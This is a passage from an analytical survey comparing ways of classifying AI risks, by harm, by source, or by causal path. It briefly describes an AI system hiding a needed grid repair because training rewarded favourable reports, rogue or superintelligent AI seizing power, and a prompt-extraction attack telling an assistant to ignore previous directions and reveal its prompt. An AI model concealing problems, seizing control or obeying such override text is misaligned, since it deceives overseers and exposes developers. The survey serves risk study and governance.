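"Malfunctions" therefore includes both a chatbot that invents a fact and a machine that escapes its makers' control, which Shah and colleagues would usually separate into mistakes and misalignment. "Systemic" is not quite the same as "structural". The report defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. That excludes a single test car with its brake switched off, the case Zwetsloot and Dafoe use to explain structural causes. The European Union's AI Act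 uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The entries under "systemic risks" also describe what people could lose, namely jobs and the ability to make their own choices. Like Weidinger's list of harms, this list of sources mixes harms and sources.

The six schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Scheme | A person means harm | The AI system itself | Error | Many actors together |
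|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose | Independently | By mistake | None |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Organizational risks | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal or state weaponization | None | Bigger or worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
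| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

The agreement is looser than it appears in the table. Yampolskiy puts a system whose designers accidentally gave it the wrong goal under "by mistake", while Shah and colleagues would usually count it as misalignment. The table omits "willful indifference" because none of its four columns describes it.

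### Dangers without precedent

A list of harms grows with experience. Shelby's team built theirs from published descriptions of harm, and nobody can collect descriptions of a disaster that has never happened. Causes are easier to list in advance, because any disaster will be either intended or unintended, and caused by either one party or many. Shah and colleagues argue that people can't wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, which makes a list that works without examples appealing.

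This kind of thinking anticipated at least one real experiment. In 2015 Yampolskiy described how somebody could flip a plus to a minus in a system's goal, so that a machine meant to cure cancer would try to cause as many cases as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues report that in 2022 researchers did nearly the same thing to an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs, changing it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier. One success among many guesses is weak evidence, and the same paper also includes the hostile alien signal. But Yampolskiy had identified the danger seven years early by working through the ways a safe system could become unsafe.

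Critch and Russell use "diffusion of responsibility" in a similar way. In one of their stories, competing companies automate their management and trade mainly with other automated companies, because those respond faster. Eventually the companies supply one another with materials, machines and electricity without humans. They use up farmland and drinking water, and by the time people agree that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. No single company planned this. The story is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but somebody who thought only about criminals and faulty machines would probably not have thought of it.

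A sceptic could object that a category can cover a danger without helping anyone notice it. "Misuse" covers nerve agents, but an engineer who reads the word may not think of them. Critch and Russell accept the general point, noting that classifying disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be exhaustive but useless. A few broad headings need examples to help anyone find a risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues supply hazards and stories for each of theirs.

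### Catastrophes with the same outcome

Sorting by harm is least informative about the largest disasters. Suppose a billion people die because terrorists use AI to design a plague, automated weapons turn a border incident into a world war, or a rogue AI seizes power. Sorting by harm would classify all three disasters as mass death.

Somebody who wants to prevent these deaths needs to know where the danger comes from. For the plague, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity and restricted access to the most dangerous models. For the AI race, they suggest measures including safety regulation and cooperation between countries. To reduce the chance of a rogue AI, they would keep AI systems away from open-ended goals and critical infrastructure until researchers have shown the systems are safe, and they would fund more research on control. They expect this last problem to need a greater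 share of technical work than the others. Restricting the public's access to a model would do little to stop a government from racing to put the same model into its weapons.

The argument also applies to smaller disasters. A city might lose its electricity because a hacker used AI to attack the grid, or because an AI system running the grid lacked the information that a line needed maintenance. Or the system might have had that information and hidden it, because its training had rewarded favorable reports. The engineers would need to keep the hacker out in the first case, give the system better information in the second, and stop trusting its reports in the third. Giving the system more information might make the third case worse, because it would have more to conceal.

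This argument assumes that the source of a danger determines the remedy. The writers support that assumption with plausible examples but don't compare how well different measures have worked. Some of their remedies also apply to more than one source of danger. Shah and colleagues, for example, include monitoring in their plans against both misuse and misalignment.

### The quarrel over "accident"

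Source-centered lists depend on judgements about what people intended and what they knew, and researchers disagree about where to draw the lines. David Krueger, an AI researcher, started one argument about this with *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He and some other readers take "accident" to mean that nobody was to blame, but he thinks the developers of a dangerous technology "should have known better".

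Besides objecting to the connotations of "accident", Krueger worries that people who hear the word will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. He said in the discussion that he hardly ever found the distinction meaningful or useful.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction. He wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume he means the deliberate case, even after he has told them many times that he doesn't. Krueger granted that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification for making this point, but answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

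Rob Bensinger, who also took part, thought it was natural to distinguish bad outcomes the developers intended from those they didn't, whatever the right words for the distinction might be. If somebody tried to become a dictator with the help of AI and lost control of it, Bensinger would call this an accident, because it doesn't matter what the person wanted if they were completely unable to achieve it. Krueger asked him what "intend" meant. It might mean that somebody sought an outcome, or only that they could have predicted it.

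Byrnes himself described a case that fits neither term. Two countries at war each tell their AI to win, both AIs do as their generals ask, and humanity dies in the crossfire. He would not call this an accident, since the AIs did what their designers wanted, and he would not necessarily call it misuse by either side. He therefore agreed with Krueger that "accident versus misuse" is a bad way to divide the risks of human extinction, though he still found the line between intended and unintended behaviour "pretty solid". Krueger doubted even that, because it would be odd to say the designers intended to wipe out humanity.

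A participant called zeshen compared AI to guns. An actor may kill somebody with a real gun that he mistook for a prop, a teenager may attack a school, and soldiers may shoot each other in a war. Better safety rules would help with the first, better laws and security with the second, and better international relations with the third. Krueger conceded only that the distinction might be useful in some very limited contexts. The comparison is a good argument for sorting by source, but it relies on three categories, so it doesn't support the two-category split that Krueger was attacking.

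His objection also identifies a real gap. Seb Farquhar, another participant, read him as saying that much of the danger comes from negligent events that nobody intended, which would lie between accident and misuse. The Uber engineers, for example, didn't want anyone to die, so their conduct wasn't misuse. But they had made what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call "dangerous trade-offs with safety", so "mistake" seems too mild. Critch and Russell's "willful indifference" describes this conduct better than anything in the other schemes, although their tree is meant for much larger harms.

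### Structure as a category or a perspective

The term "structural" causes similar trouble. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is primarily a perspective from which to look at any risk, which means looking for incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do harm. On this view, accidents and crimes can have structural causes too, so it makes sense to ask how important those causes are for a particular risk, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

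They then distinguish two groups of risks that this perspective brings out. The first is AI risks with structural causes, where incentives lead people to build, release or use AI dangerously. The Uber crash is one example. Another is the spread of language models that people later use for misinformation, if researchers published the models to improve their reputations.

The second group consists of "non-AI" risks that AI makes worse. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped countries find each other's hidden missiles, a government that feared losing its missiles might fire first in a crisis. This war could happen without any AI system going wrong or taking part in the fighting.

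The distinction matters for prevention because a safer AI model could reduce many risks in the first group and do nothing about the missiles. It also shows how much the four-part lists group under one heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* might not count either example as systemic, since neither one car nor one army's missile-tracking software amounts to widespread deployment across society.

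Clarke and Whittlestone say that the Uber crash could also be "well-described" as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. A commenter objected that the engineers had chosen to look good at the expense of safety. The post's side largely accepted this, withdrew "well-described" and said that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could still sort each case by whichever of these it "mostly" involved, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

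Part of the disagreement comes from two different tests for "structural". Shah and colleagues apply the word to harms that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented. The Uber crash fails this test if any one engineer could have left the brake on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would stay much the same if one person behaved differently. The crash may well pass that test, because the next engineer would have faced the same competitors and chief executive. An investigator who wants to explain one death and a regulator who wants to prevent future deaths can therefore label the same crash differently and both be right.

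The discussion under Clarke and Whittlestone's post also includes a suggestion to describe what people knew using five grades from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance that the person should have known about) and accident. The Uber engineers would probably count as reckless. X-corp would be reckless or worse, depending on how seriously its managers took the complaints. But these grades apply only to people, so a list that used them would still need a heading for AI systems that knowingly cause harm, and another for harm that results from many people's reasonable decisions.

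## The case for recording both source and harm

Lists of harms tend to include some sources, as Weidinger's did with "Malicious Uses", and lists of sources tend to include some harms, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did with lost jobs. Some researchers therefore record both. The simpler method is to label each risk with its source and its harm. The more ambitious method is to describe the chain of events that connects them.

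### Two labels: the AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository uses two labels. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched an index of academic literature and seven preprint servers for works that propose a classification of AI risks. Citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two of the researchers screened these with software that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. They stopped once several conditions were met, including a run of 50 irrelevant records, which left 9,343 records unscreened.

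A queue like this can rank a good paper too low to be noticed. The team knew of four works that should turn up, but a bug had left one of them several thousand places down. A second program that worked differently put that paper among its first two suggestions.

The team read 91 works in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. The database search supplied only 21 of these. The team excluded works not written in English and works about a single industry or kind of risk, so a specialised list of dangers in medical diagnosis would not appear.

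The researchers then copied out 1,725 risks in their original wording and looked for a way to classify them. They used best-fit framework synthesis, which starts with an existing classification scheme. Researchers apply the scheme to the entries, change the categories where entries don't fit, and repeat until the categories are stable.

The team wanted a single frame of reference but found that the works they had collected were of two kinds. "Causal frameworks" explained how, when or why a risk might arise, while "domain frameworks" listed specific hazards and harms without exploring their causes. Neither kind could replace the other. A privacy leak can have several causes, so it has no fixed place in a scheme of causes. A heading such as "on purpose, after deployment" covers both a forged bank letter and a nerve agent, so it is too broad to be much use alone. The team therefore kept one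 classification of each kind.

For causes, they started from Yampolskiy's eight paths and revised them over three rounds. The result asks three separate questions:

- *Entity*: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- *Intent*: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing*: does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question has "other" as a third answer. "Intentional" means that the outcome was expected, so it is closer to foreseeing a harm than to wanting it. A company that releases a chatbot knowing that fraudsters will use it might therefore count as causing fraud intentionally, even though it would prefer that they didn't use it.

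For harms, they started from the 2022 version of Weidinger's list and extended it to cover risks that did not fit. The new version has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

One person labelled each entry, following the original author's wording instead of guessing what the author meant. The team could label 1,480 entries by cause and 1,506 by domain. The others were mostly too vague or did not describe a risk. Among the entries labelled by cause, the cause is an AI system in 42% and a human in 38%. The most common combination of actor, intent and timing, at 18%, is a human who causes harm intentionally after deployment. The next, at 14%, is an AI system that causes harm unintentionally after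 deployment. These figures show how often writers name a kind of risk, which may be very different from how often it occurs.

Under the team's definitions, the pensioner's two losses would probably get these labels:

| Label | The fraudster's letter | The false tax advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | AI |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
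| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | Misinformation |
| Subdomain | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | False or misleading information |

The domain label separates the two losses just as Weidinger's list did, because the new version keeps a heading for malicious use. Slattery and colleagues also added causes such as "Competitive dynamics" and "Governance failure" under socioeconomic and environmental harm. They describe the domains as covering both hazards and harms, so they mixed the two deliberately. But anyone looking for every entry in which people lose money would have to search several domains.

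Recording both source and harm is more useful than recording only one. The team suggests that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and that companies worried about the development phase look at the 13% of risks that arise before deployment. A company can do both with the same database. A regulator can collect every entry about leaked personal data and then separate the leaks that people cause on purpose from those that nobody expected.

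### What has to happen before anyone gets hurt

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* proposes recording each risk more fully, on a card with its definition, its place in lists such as Weidinger's and Shelby's, evidence of harm and a sample of harmful output from a real model.

One field pairs each type of harm with whoever would suffer it. The paper distinguishes five groups: companies that provide a model, developers, people who read the model's text, people who publish it, and outsiders it describes. The outsiders can be especially vulnerable because they may not know the text exists.

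Another field records the actions required for the harm to occur. The card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack and legal harm to the publisher. The first two can result from the text alone, but the publisher is at risk only for publishing the text without disavowing it.

A second example is a leak of the hidden instructions, or prompt, that a developer gives a chatbot. In December 2022, an attacker told an assistant to ignore its previous directions and return the first 50 words of its prompt, and it did. According to the card, this does damage only if an outsider extracts the secret text, realises that it is genuine, and acts on it. Until the outsider acts, the leak is only a hazard. After that, the developer could lose money or reputation, and the provider could face legal trouble.

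The conditions on this card form a short path. But a card has no separate field for whether a person or an AI system was responsible, or whether anyone intended the result, so it records the harm better than the source. The harm categories are also used inconsistently. The paper adopts Shelby's five types and adds legal harm, but the two finished examples also use "psychological" and "financial", which are not among the six.

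Cards are meant for risks with a demonstrable harm, and the paper's starter set leaves out risks that other writers mention but don't substantiate. This keeps speculation out of an audit, but it also makes the format a poor fit for the unprecedented dangers that most worry people who sort risks by source.

### Paths to catastrophe

Chin (2025) examines those dangers in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and complains that writers rarely explain, step by step, how today's AI systems could come to threaten humanity. The paper covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

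Chin first describes each risk along seven dimensions. In gradual loss of control, many small disruptions weaken society until some critical event causes a catastrophe. It comes out like this:

| Dimension | What it records | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want | Variable, or competent |
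| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent is responsible or several interact | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes follow in a line or involve feedback loops and cascades | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to third parties | Internalized |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | Variable, or first-order |

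Two rows list alternatives because Chin describes competency and order as "variable" in the detailed discussion but as "competent" and "first-order" in the paper's closing summary. If one author can label the same risk in two ways, the categories probably need sharper definitions.

The dimensions are meant to suggest precautions. For intentional harm, Chin recommends that companies check who their customers are. Where several AI agents interact, somebody should map the interactions. Traditional risk management may not be enough for non-linear risks, so engineers may need methods designed for complex systems.

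These are still labels, though there are seven of them. The second half of the analysis is a path for each risk, from hazard to event to consequence. The path for gradual loss of control is as follows.

1. Companies develop AI systems that can do many kinds of work. This is the hazard, although most people would regard it as good news.
2. The systems come into wide use.
3. They displace people from jobs that pay a living. This is the event.
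4. People without such jobs can't afford what they need to survive, and humans lose their autonomy. This is the consequence.

Once the steps are in order, one can ask where to intervene. Chin sees little chance to intervene at the first step, because people want capable AI. Most interventions would come later, in managing how society adopts the systems and ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs. In a biological attack, by contrast, a malicious person uses an AI tool for biological design to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Developers could limit what the tool can do, and health authorities could prepare to make a pandemic less severe.

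Writing down the steps also shows which ones need more support. The last step above, in which people lose their wages and then their means of survival, assumes that no government helps them. A critic can dispute that assumption without disputing the whole idea of gradual loss of control. The label "structural risk" is too general to dispute in this way.

A path can also record a slow cause separately from the sudden event it leads to. Chin compares gradual loss of control with the flash crash of 2010. The market fell within minutes, but traders had handed much of their business over to algorithms over a period of years.

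The method works less well for sudden loss of control, in which an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over. Chin notes that arguments for this danger usually present catastrophe as the default result of building a misaligned superintelligence, without describing the physical steps. The paper takes these steps from a work of fiction, where the AI makes bioweapons and builds drones. If the drones seem implausible, that is little evidence against the general argument, since a superintelligent system might do something else.

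### Paths a computer can read

Chin's paths are prose and flowcharts, which are hard to search once there are hundreds. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) offers a format that computers can read. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document and manage the risks of systems it classes as high-risk, and the team wanted companies to be able to update and share this information as the systems change.

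The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 kinds of things, such as "AI system" and "risk source", and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms. With both, a person can record a case as a graph, which is a network of points joined by named links. In the graph, an AI system has a risk, which arises from a risk source and leads to a consequence and then to an impact.

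AIRO separates consequence from impact because it draws on both ISO standards, which concern an organisation's objectives, and the AI Act, which concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, and an impact is the effect of that outcome on individuals, groups, society or the environment. A "risk control", meaning a measure to detect, reduce or remove a danger, can apply to the source, the risk, the consequence or the impact.

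One of the team's cases is a facial recognition system that Uber used to verify its drivers' identities. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost his contract and his licences. Drivers reported such failures, especially drivers from ethnic minorities. The source could be described as software that recognises some faces less reliably than others, the consequence as a failed identity check, and the impact as an unfair dismissal. Uber could address the source by improving the software. Or it could leave the source alone and have a person review each failed check before anyone loses his job, to stop the consequence from leading to the impact.

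Golpayegani and colleagues tested the format on only three cases, one of them invented, and call this evaluation limited. By their own count, 22 works by others had reused AIRO by July 2026, and eight had reused VAIR. This reuse is decent evidence that other people find the vocabulary usable, but not that it makes any AI system safer. VAIR also covers sources in more detail than harms, with 44 terms for risk sources but only four for consequences, five for impacts and seven for areas of impact. Anyone who wanted to describe in detail what victims suffered would have to add terms.

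### What the labels lose

Labels don't record the order of events. Suppose one pensioner falls ill because he lost his savings to fraud, and another loses his savings to fraud because an illness made him easier to deceive. Both cases would get the labels "fraud" and "illness". But quick compensation might protect the first man's health, while the second man needed someone to check his letters before he replied.

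The source label also tends to record only one link in the causal chain. For Hendrycks and colleagues' leaked model, the Repository would probably record an intentional human act after deployment, which describes the criminal who used the model but omits the race that made its developer careless about security. Recording the path to the harm would include both the race and the criminal's act.

A second problem is that a harm can have joint causes. Golpayegani and colleagues' third case is VioGén, a system Spanish police use to assess how likely a victim of gender violence is to be attacked again by the same person. The score helps determine whether she gets police protection. It depends on a questionnaire that victims answer when they file a report, and ambiguous questions or bad timing could make the prediction wrong. Officers could raise the score as a safeguard, but an external audit that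 the team cites reported that in most cases they trusted the system despite warning signs.

A woman in danger could therefore go without protection because the system scored her too low and an officer left the score unchanged. Either a better questionnaire or a more sceptical officer might have helped her. The Repository would naturally label the entity "other", since neither the human nor the AI caused the harm alone. But it also uses "other" for risks whose authors didn't make clear who or what caused them. About a fifth of the labelled entries are marked "other", and the label alone doesn't show which have joint causes and which are vague. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and say that the lists they collected rarely theorised explicitly about such interactions between humans and AI.

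Finally, a harm can become the source of another harm. Chin's example is mass unemployment that leads to political instability. In another of the paper's paths, a race between countries to develop AI raises tensions and leads to a war that almost any small event could set off. The Repository assigns every entry to the single most relevant domain, so a coder would have to decide whether such an entry was mainly about the race or the war. The team says it could not capture interactions between risks.

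Allowing more labels per entry, such as two entities and three domains, would solve part of the problem with joint causes, but it wouldn't show the order of events. An entry labeled both "unemployment" and "unrest" could mean that unemployed people rioted, or that riots drove employers away.

### What the paths cost

Writing a path takes more work than assigning a label, because a coder can assign a label from a sentence or two about the risk but has to know or imagine what happens at each stage to write a path. None of these papers measured how long a path takes to write, but the Repository has around 1,500 labelled risks, while Chin wrote six paths and Golpayegani and colleagues modelled three cases, annotating them by hand. The comparison is rough, because the projects had different aims and the ontology team spent most of its effort on the vocabulary.

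Using detailed records is also expensive. The Risk Cards paper recommends that people rather than automatic tests probe a model for each risk. It admits that this may be too costly for small companies and laboratories, and that repeatedly reading harmful text is hard on the testers.

Chin says that each of the six paths is also a single scenario and doesn't cover all the ways its risk could unfold. The label "weapon development" applies however the attacker gets the weapon, but Chin's biological path describes an attacker who uses a design tool. A government that guarded every step of that path could still miss somebody who stole a pathogen from a laboratory and asked a chatbot how to spread it.

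Counting is harder still, because one writer might divide the pensioner's fraud into four steps and another into nine, and neither would be wrong. If a harm has three causes, it isn't obvious whether to count it once or three times. Writers can also choose different starting points. Chin admits the line between hazards and other risk sources is somewhat subjective, and treats a model's capabilities as the hazard where possible, which fits what the leading AI developers already test for. Chin's paths also have no probabilities, so readers can't tell from them which path deserves the most money.

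A shared vocabulary like VAIR solves some of this. If everyone describes steps in the same terms, a computer can count how often a particular source leads to a particular impact. But somebody has to decide whether "lost contract" and "unfair dismissal" are the same impact. Paths can't replace classification, because the steps in them have to be classified too.

Someone who has the path from source to harm can work out both labels later, but the two labels aren't enough to reconstruct the path. It therefore seems sensible to label every risk and write paths only for the few that are grave or puzzling enough to justify the effort. An insurer who wants to know how often chatbots cost people their savings can manage with labels, as long as one of them records the loss. A police force needs the path if it wants to know why a woman at risk got no protection.

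## What each way of sorting leaves out

A label can only record a risk that the list has a place for. Slattery and colleagues learned what Weidinger's 2022 list had no place for when they extended it into the domain labels of the AI Risk Repository. Three kinds of risk most often failed to fit:

- failures and limitations of AI systems, including systems that pursue goals of their own
- weak points in the security of AI systems, and attacks that exploit them
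- competition between developers, and other failures to govern the technology

The headings that now cover these risks hold about 38% of the Repository's labelled entries, so the gap was large. Some of it was inevitable because most of these risks are not harms. A race between companies hurts nobody until one of them releases something dangerous, and a security flaw is only a hazard until somebody exploits it. Many works in the Repository sort by source, so a list of harms will lack places for some of their entries. If a rushed company releases a chatbot that leaks medical records, Weidinger's list does have a place for the leak.

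Weidinger's list also leaves out some harms. It covers false medical advice and people who use a model to build weapons, but it has no obvious heading for deaths from faulty machinery, such as when the software that runs a power grid fails and patients on ventilators die. Abercrombie's list covers such deaths under physical harm. Weidinger's list has this gap because it was written about language models, which in 2022 mostly produced text, not because it sorts by harm.

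### Six lists compared

Slattery and colleagues also recorded which of their 24 subdomains each collected work mentions. Each work mentions eight on average, with a range of one to 20. Their supplementary tables let readers compare three lists of harms with three lists of sources.

The three harm lists are Weidinger's 2022 list, Shelby's list, and *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), by Solaiman and colleagues. The works that sort by source are Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, Critch and Russell's paper, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues. The last of these deals with dangerous abilities a model might have, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers. The numbers in the table are the subdomains each work mentions.

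| Domain (number of subdomains) | Weidinger | Shelby | Solaiman | Hendrycks | Critch and Russell | Shevlane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (3) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and security (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious actors and misuse (3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-computer interaction (2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
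| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (6) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (24) | 13 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Together, the harm lists cover 14 subdomains and the source lists cover eight. Only three appear in both kinds of list: disinformation and surveillance on a large scale, cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power. The harm lists all leave out competition, failed governance and everything in the last domain, while the source lists all leave out discrimination, privacy, false information and people relying too much on a chatbot.

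All six leave out attacks on AI systems, the loss of a shared picture of reality, systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, the welfare of AI systems, and dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. The last omission is odd, because Critch and Russell's story about automated companies that trade with one another surely describes such a danger. But the coder could give each entry only one domain label, and evidently chose a different one for this story.

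The comparison also favours the harm lists, because the 24 subdomains were developed from one of them. It counts only the risks a work mentions, even if its headings could cover others. "Malicious use" in Hendrycks's scheme could cover the fraud against the pensioner, but the coder found no entry about fraud there and gave no mark for it. The six works are illustrations, not a random sample.

One can check for this bias by comparing which causes the same works cover. Under Slattery and colleagues' labels for causes, Weidinger's and Shelby's lists include risks that humans cause and risks that AI systems cause, both on purpose and by accident. They lack only risks that arise before deployment, which Solaiman's list also includes. Shevlane's paper, by contrast, has only risks that an AI system causes intentionally. This measure is crude, since one entry is enough for a work to count as covering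 a type of cause. Still, lists of harms overlook only some causes, mainly misaligned systems and competitive pressure.

### Who pays

A list of sources can cover a danger without showing who it harms. "Misuse" describes both a fraud that takes a million pounds from a bank and one that takes a thousand pounds each from a thousand pensioners. The bank can write off the loss, but some of the pensioners won't be able to pay their heating bills.

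Unequal effects on different groups are even easier to miss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both study distribution shift, which occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data. Safety researchers examine how much worse the model performs, while ethics researchers examine whether it becomes less fair.

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained in another country, and its error rate goes up from 5% to 6%. The increase may be tolerable if the extra errors are spread evenly, but if they all fall on a minority that makes up a tenth of the patients, that minority's error rate has gone from 5% to 15%. The label "Mistake, caused by unfamiliar data" fits both cases, so an engineer who has only that label might put off the repair.

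The two fields also use different words. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found words such as "disparity", "injustice" and "recourse" almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and words such as "catastrophic" and "backdoor" in the safety papers. Recourse means a way to challenge a decision. Someone refused a loan by a machine needs recourse whether the refusal came from malice, a bug or bad data, but people who sort risks by cause have little reason to think of it.

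Someone compiling a list of sources could add a column for victims, but the list would then also record harm, at least in part.

### Small harms that add up

Most lists of catastrophic risks deliberately leave out small harms, so they may miss some catastrophes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could end civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects.

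The *decisive* way is an abrupt event on a huge scale. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that only wants to make paperclips and kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. In the *accumulative* way, which is much like Chin's gradual loss of control, lesser disruptions add up until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

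The accumulative process has four stages. First, many different AI systems cause disturbances, and each disturbance affects only some institutions. The disturbances then spread through the connections between institutions, for example from a bank to the companies that borrow from it. Next, they amplify one another through feedback, as when a government watches its citizens more closely, the citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, the system reaches a threshold beyond which even a small shock can bring it down.

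Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI assistants feed people personalised propaganda, criminals break into household devices, and citizens censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust the news or their governments hinder efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into large wars.

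Neither kind of list would record this properly. Weidinger's list includes most of the contributing problems, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, but treats them as separate. A list of catastrophes sorted by source would probably record the cyberattack as misuse and omit the years of decline that made it fatal. The category "structural risk" would fit the decline quite well, but only if the list included risks that are not catastrophic individually.

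Writers usually separate existential risks from social ones by how far the damage reaches and whether people can recover from it. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this test excludes the smaller harms that together cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh calls the result a "risk fragmentation problem", in which dangers can build up unnoticed between the separate frameworks for social, extreme and existential risks.

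It is unclear how likely such a collapse is. The scenario is invented, and its trigger is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be on most lists of catastrophes by itself. The story therefore doesn't really show that minor harms can bring down a civilisation after a modest shock.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but it did not lead to an unrecoverable collapse, so it is weak evidence that they do permanent damage.

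A further objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and proposes computer simulations and a search for early warning signs. But the paper leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which signs would precede them. For now, the hypothesis is a good reason to ask how small harms might combine before dropping them from a list, but it gives no way to tell which ones to worry about.

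### Subject or sorting principle?

Many of these gaps may be due more to a list's scope than to how it sorts risks. Kasirzadeh cites Weidinger's 2021 report as an example of work that contrasts social and ethical risks with those of superintelligent or "strong" AI, and the 2022 version covers only language models. Its scope therefore excluded a machine that takes over the world, regardless of how it sorted the risks.

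Writers on catastrophe also exclude risks by severity. Critch and Russell consider only harm to a whole society, and the other two source-centered works are limited by their titles to "catastrophic" and "extreme" risks. An unfairly refused mortgage is too small a harm for any of them to include, however they sort risks. A work by Hammond and colleagues excludes the most, since it mentions only one of the 24 subdomains, multi-agent risks.

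Separating the two explanations requires lists that apply one sorting principle to the subject that usually goes with the other, and a few such lists exist.

Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021) sorts by source but doesn't leave out discrimination, which is its main concern. It classifies everyday bias by the stage at which it enters. For instance, the training data may contain too few people from some group, or the developers may measure arrests when they want to know about crimes.

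Two works in the Repository's coverage tables suggest the same thing. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), by Steimers and Schneider, mentions unfair discrimination as well as misalignment and competition. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which had the same three headings as the 2026 edition, mentions 11 subdomains, including discrimination, privacy, job quality and environmental damage, as well as AI systems that pursue their own goals.

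Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) instead sorts the gravest dangers by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never develop much further. In a "shriek", it does develop further, but into something narrow and mostly undesirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses what was worth having. The bangs include both a badly programmed superintelligence and nuclear war. Sorting by outcome can therefore include misaligned machines, but it groups them with dangers that have little else in common with them.

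Lists of harms from ordinary AI can also grow. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues published *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which still has areas such as misinformation and malicious use but covers more than language models. Slattery and colleagues found 15 subdomains in it, two more than in the 2022 list, and one of the additions is AI that pursues its own goals. They also found that Abercrombie's list of harms includes competition and security flaws.

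Subject and severity thus explain much, and probably most, of what is missing. The sorting principle may explain some of the rest, since a danger that hasn't harmed anyone yet is easy to leave out when every heading names a harm. Abercrombie's list covers 13 subdomains but none of the six in AI system safety, and the 2023 list covers only one of those six.

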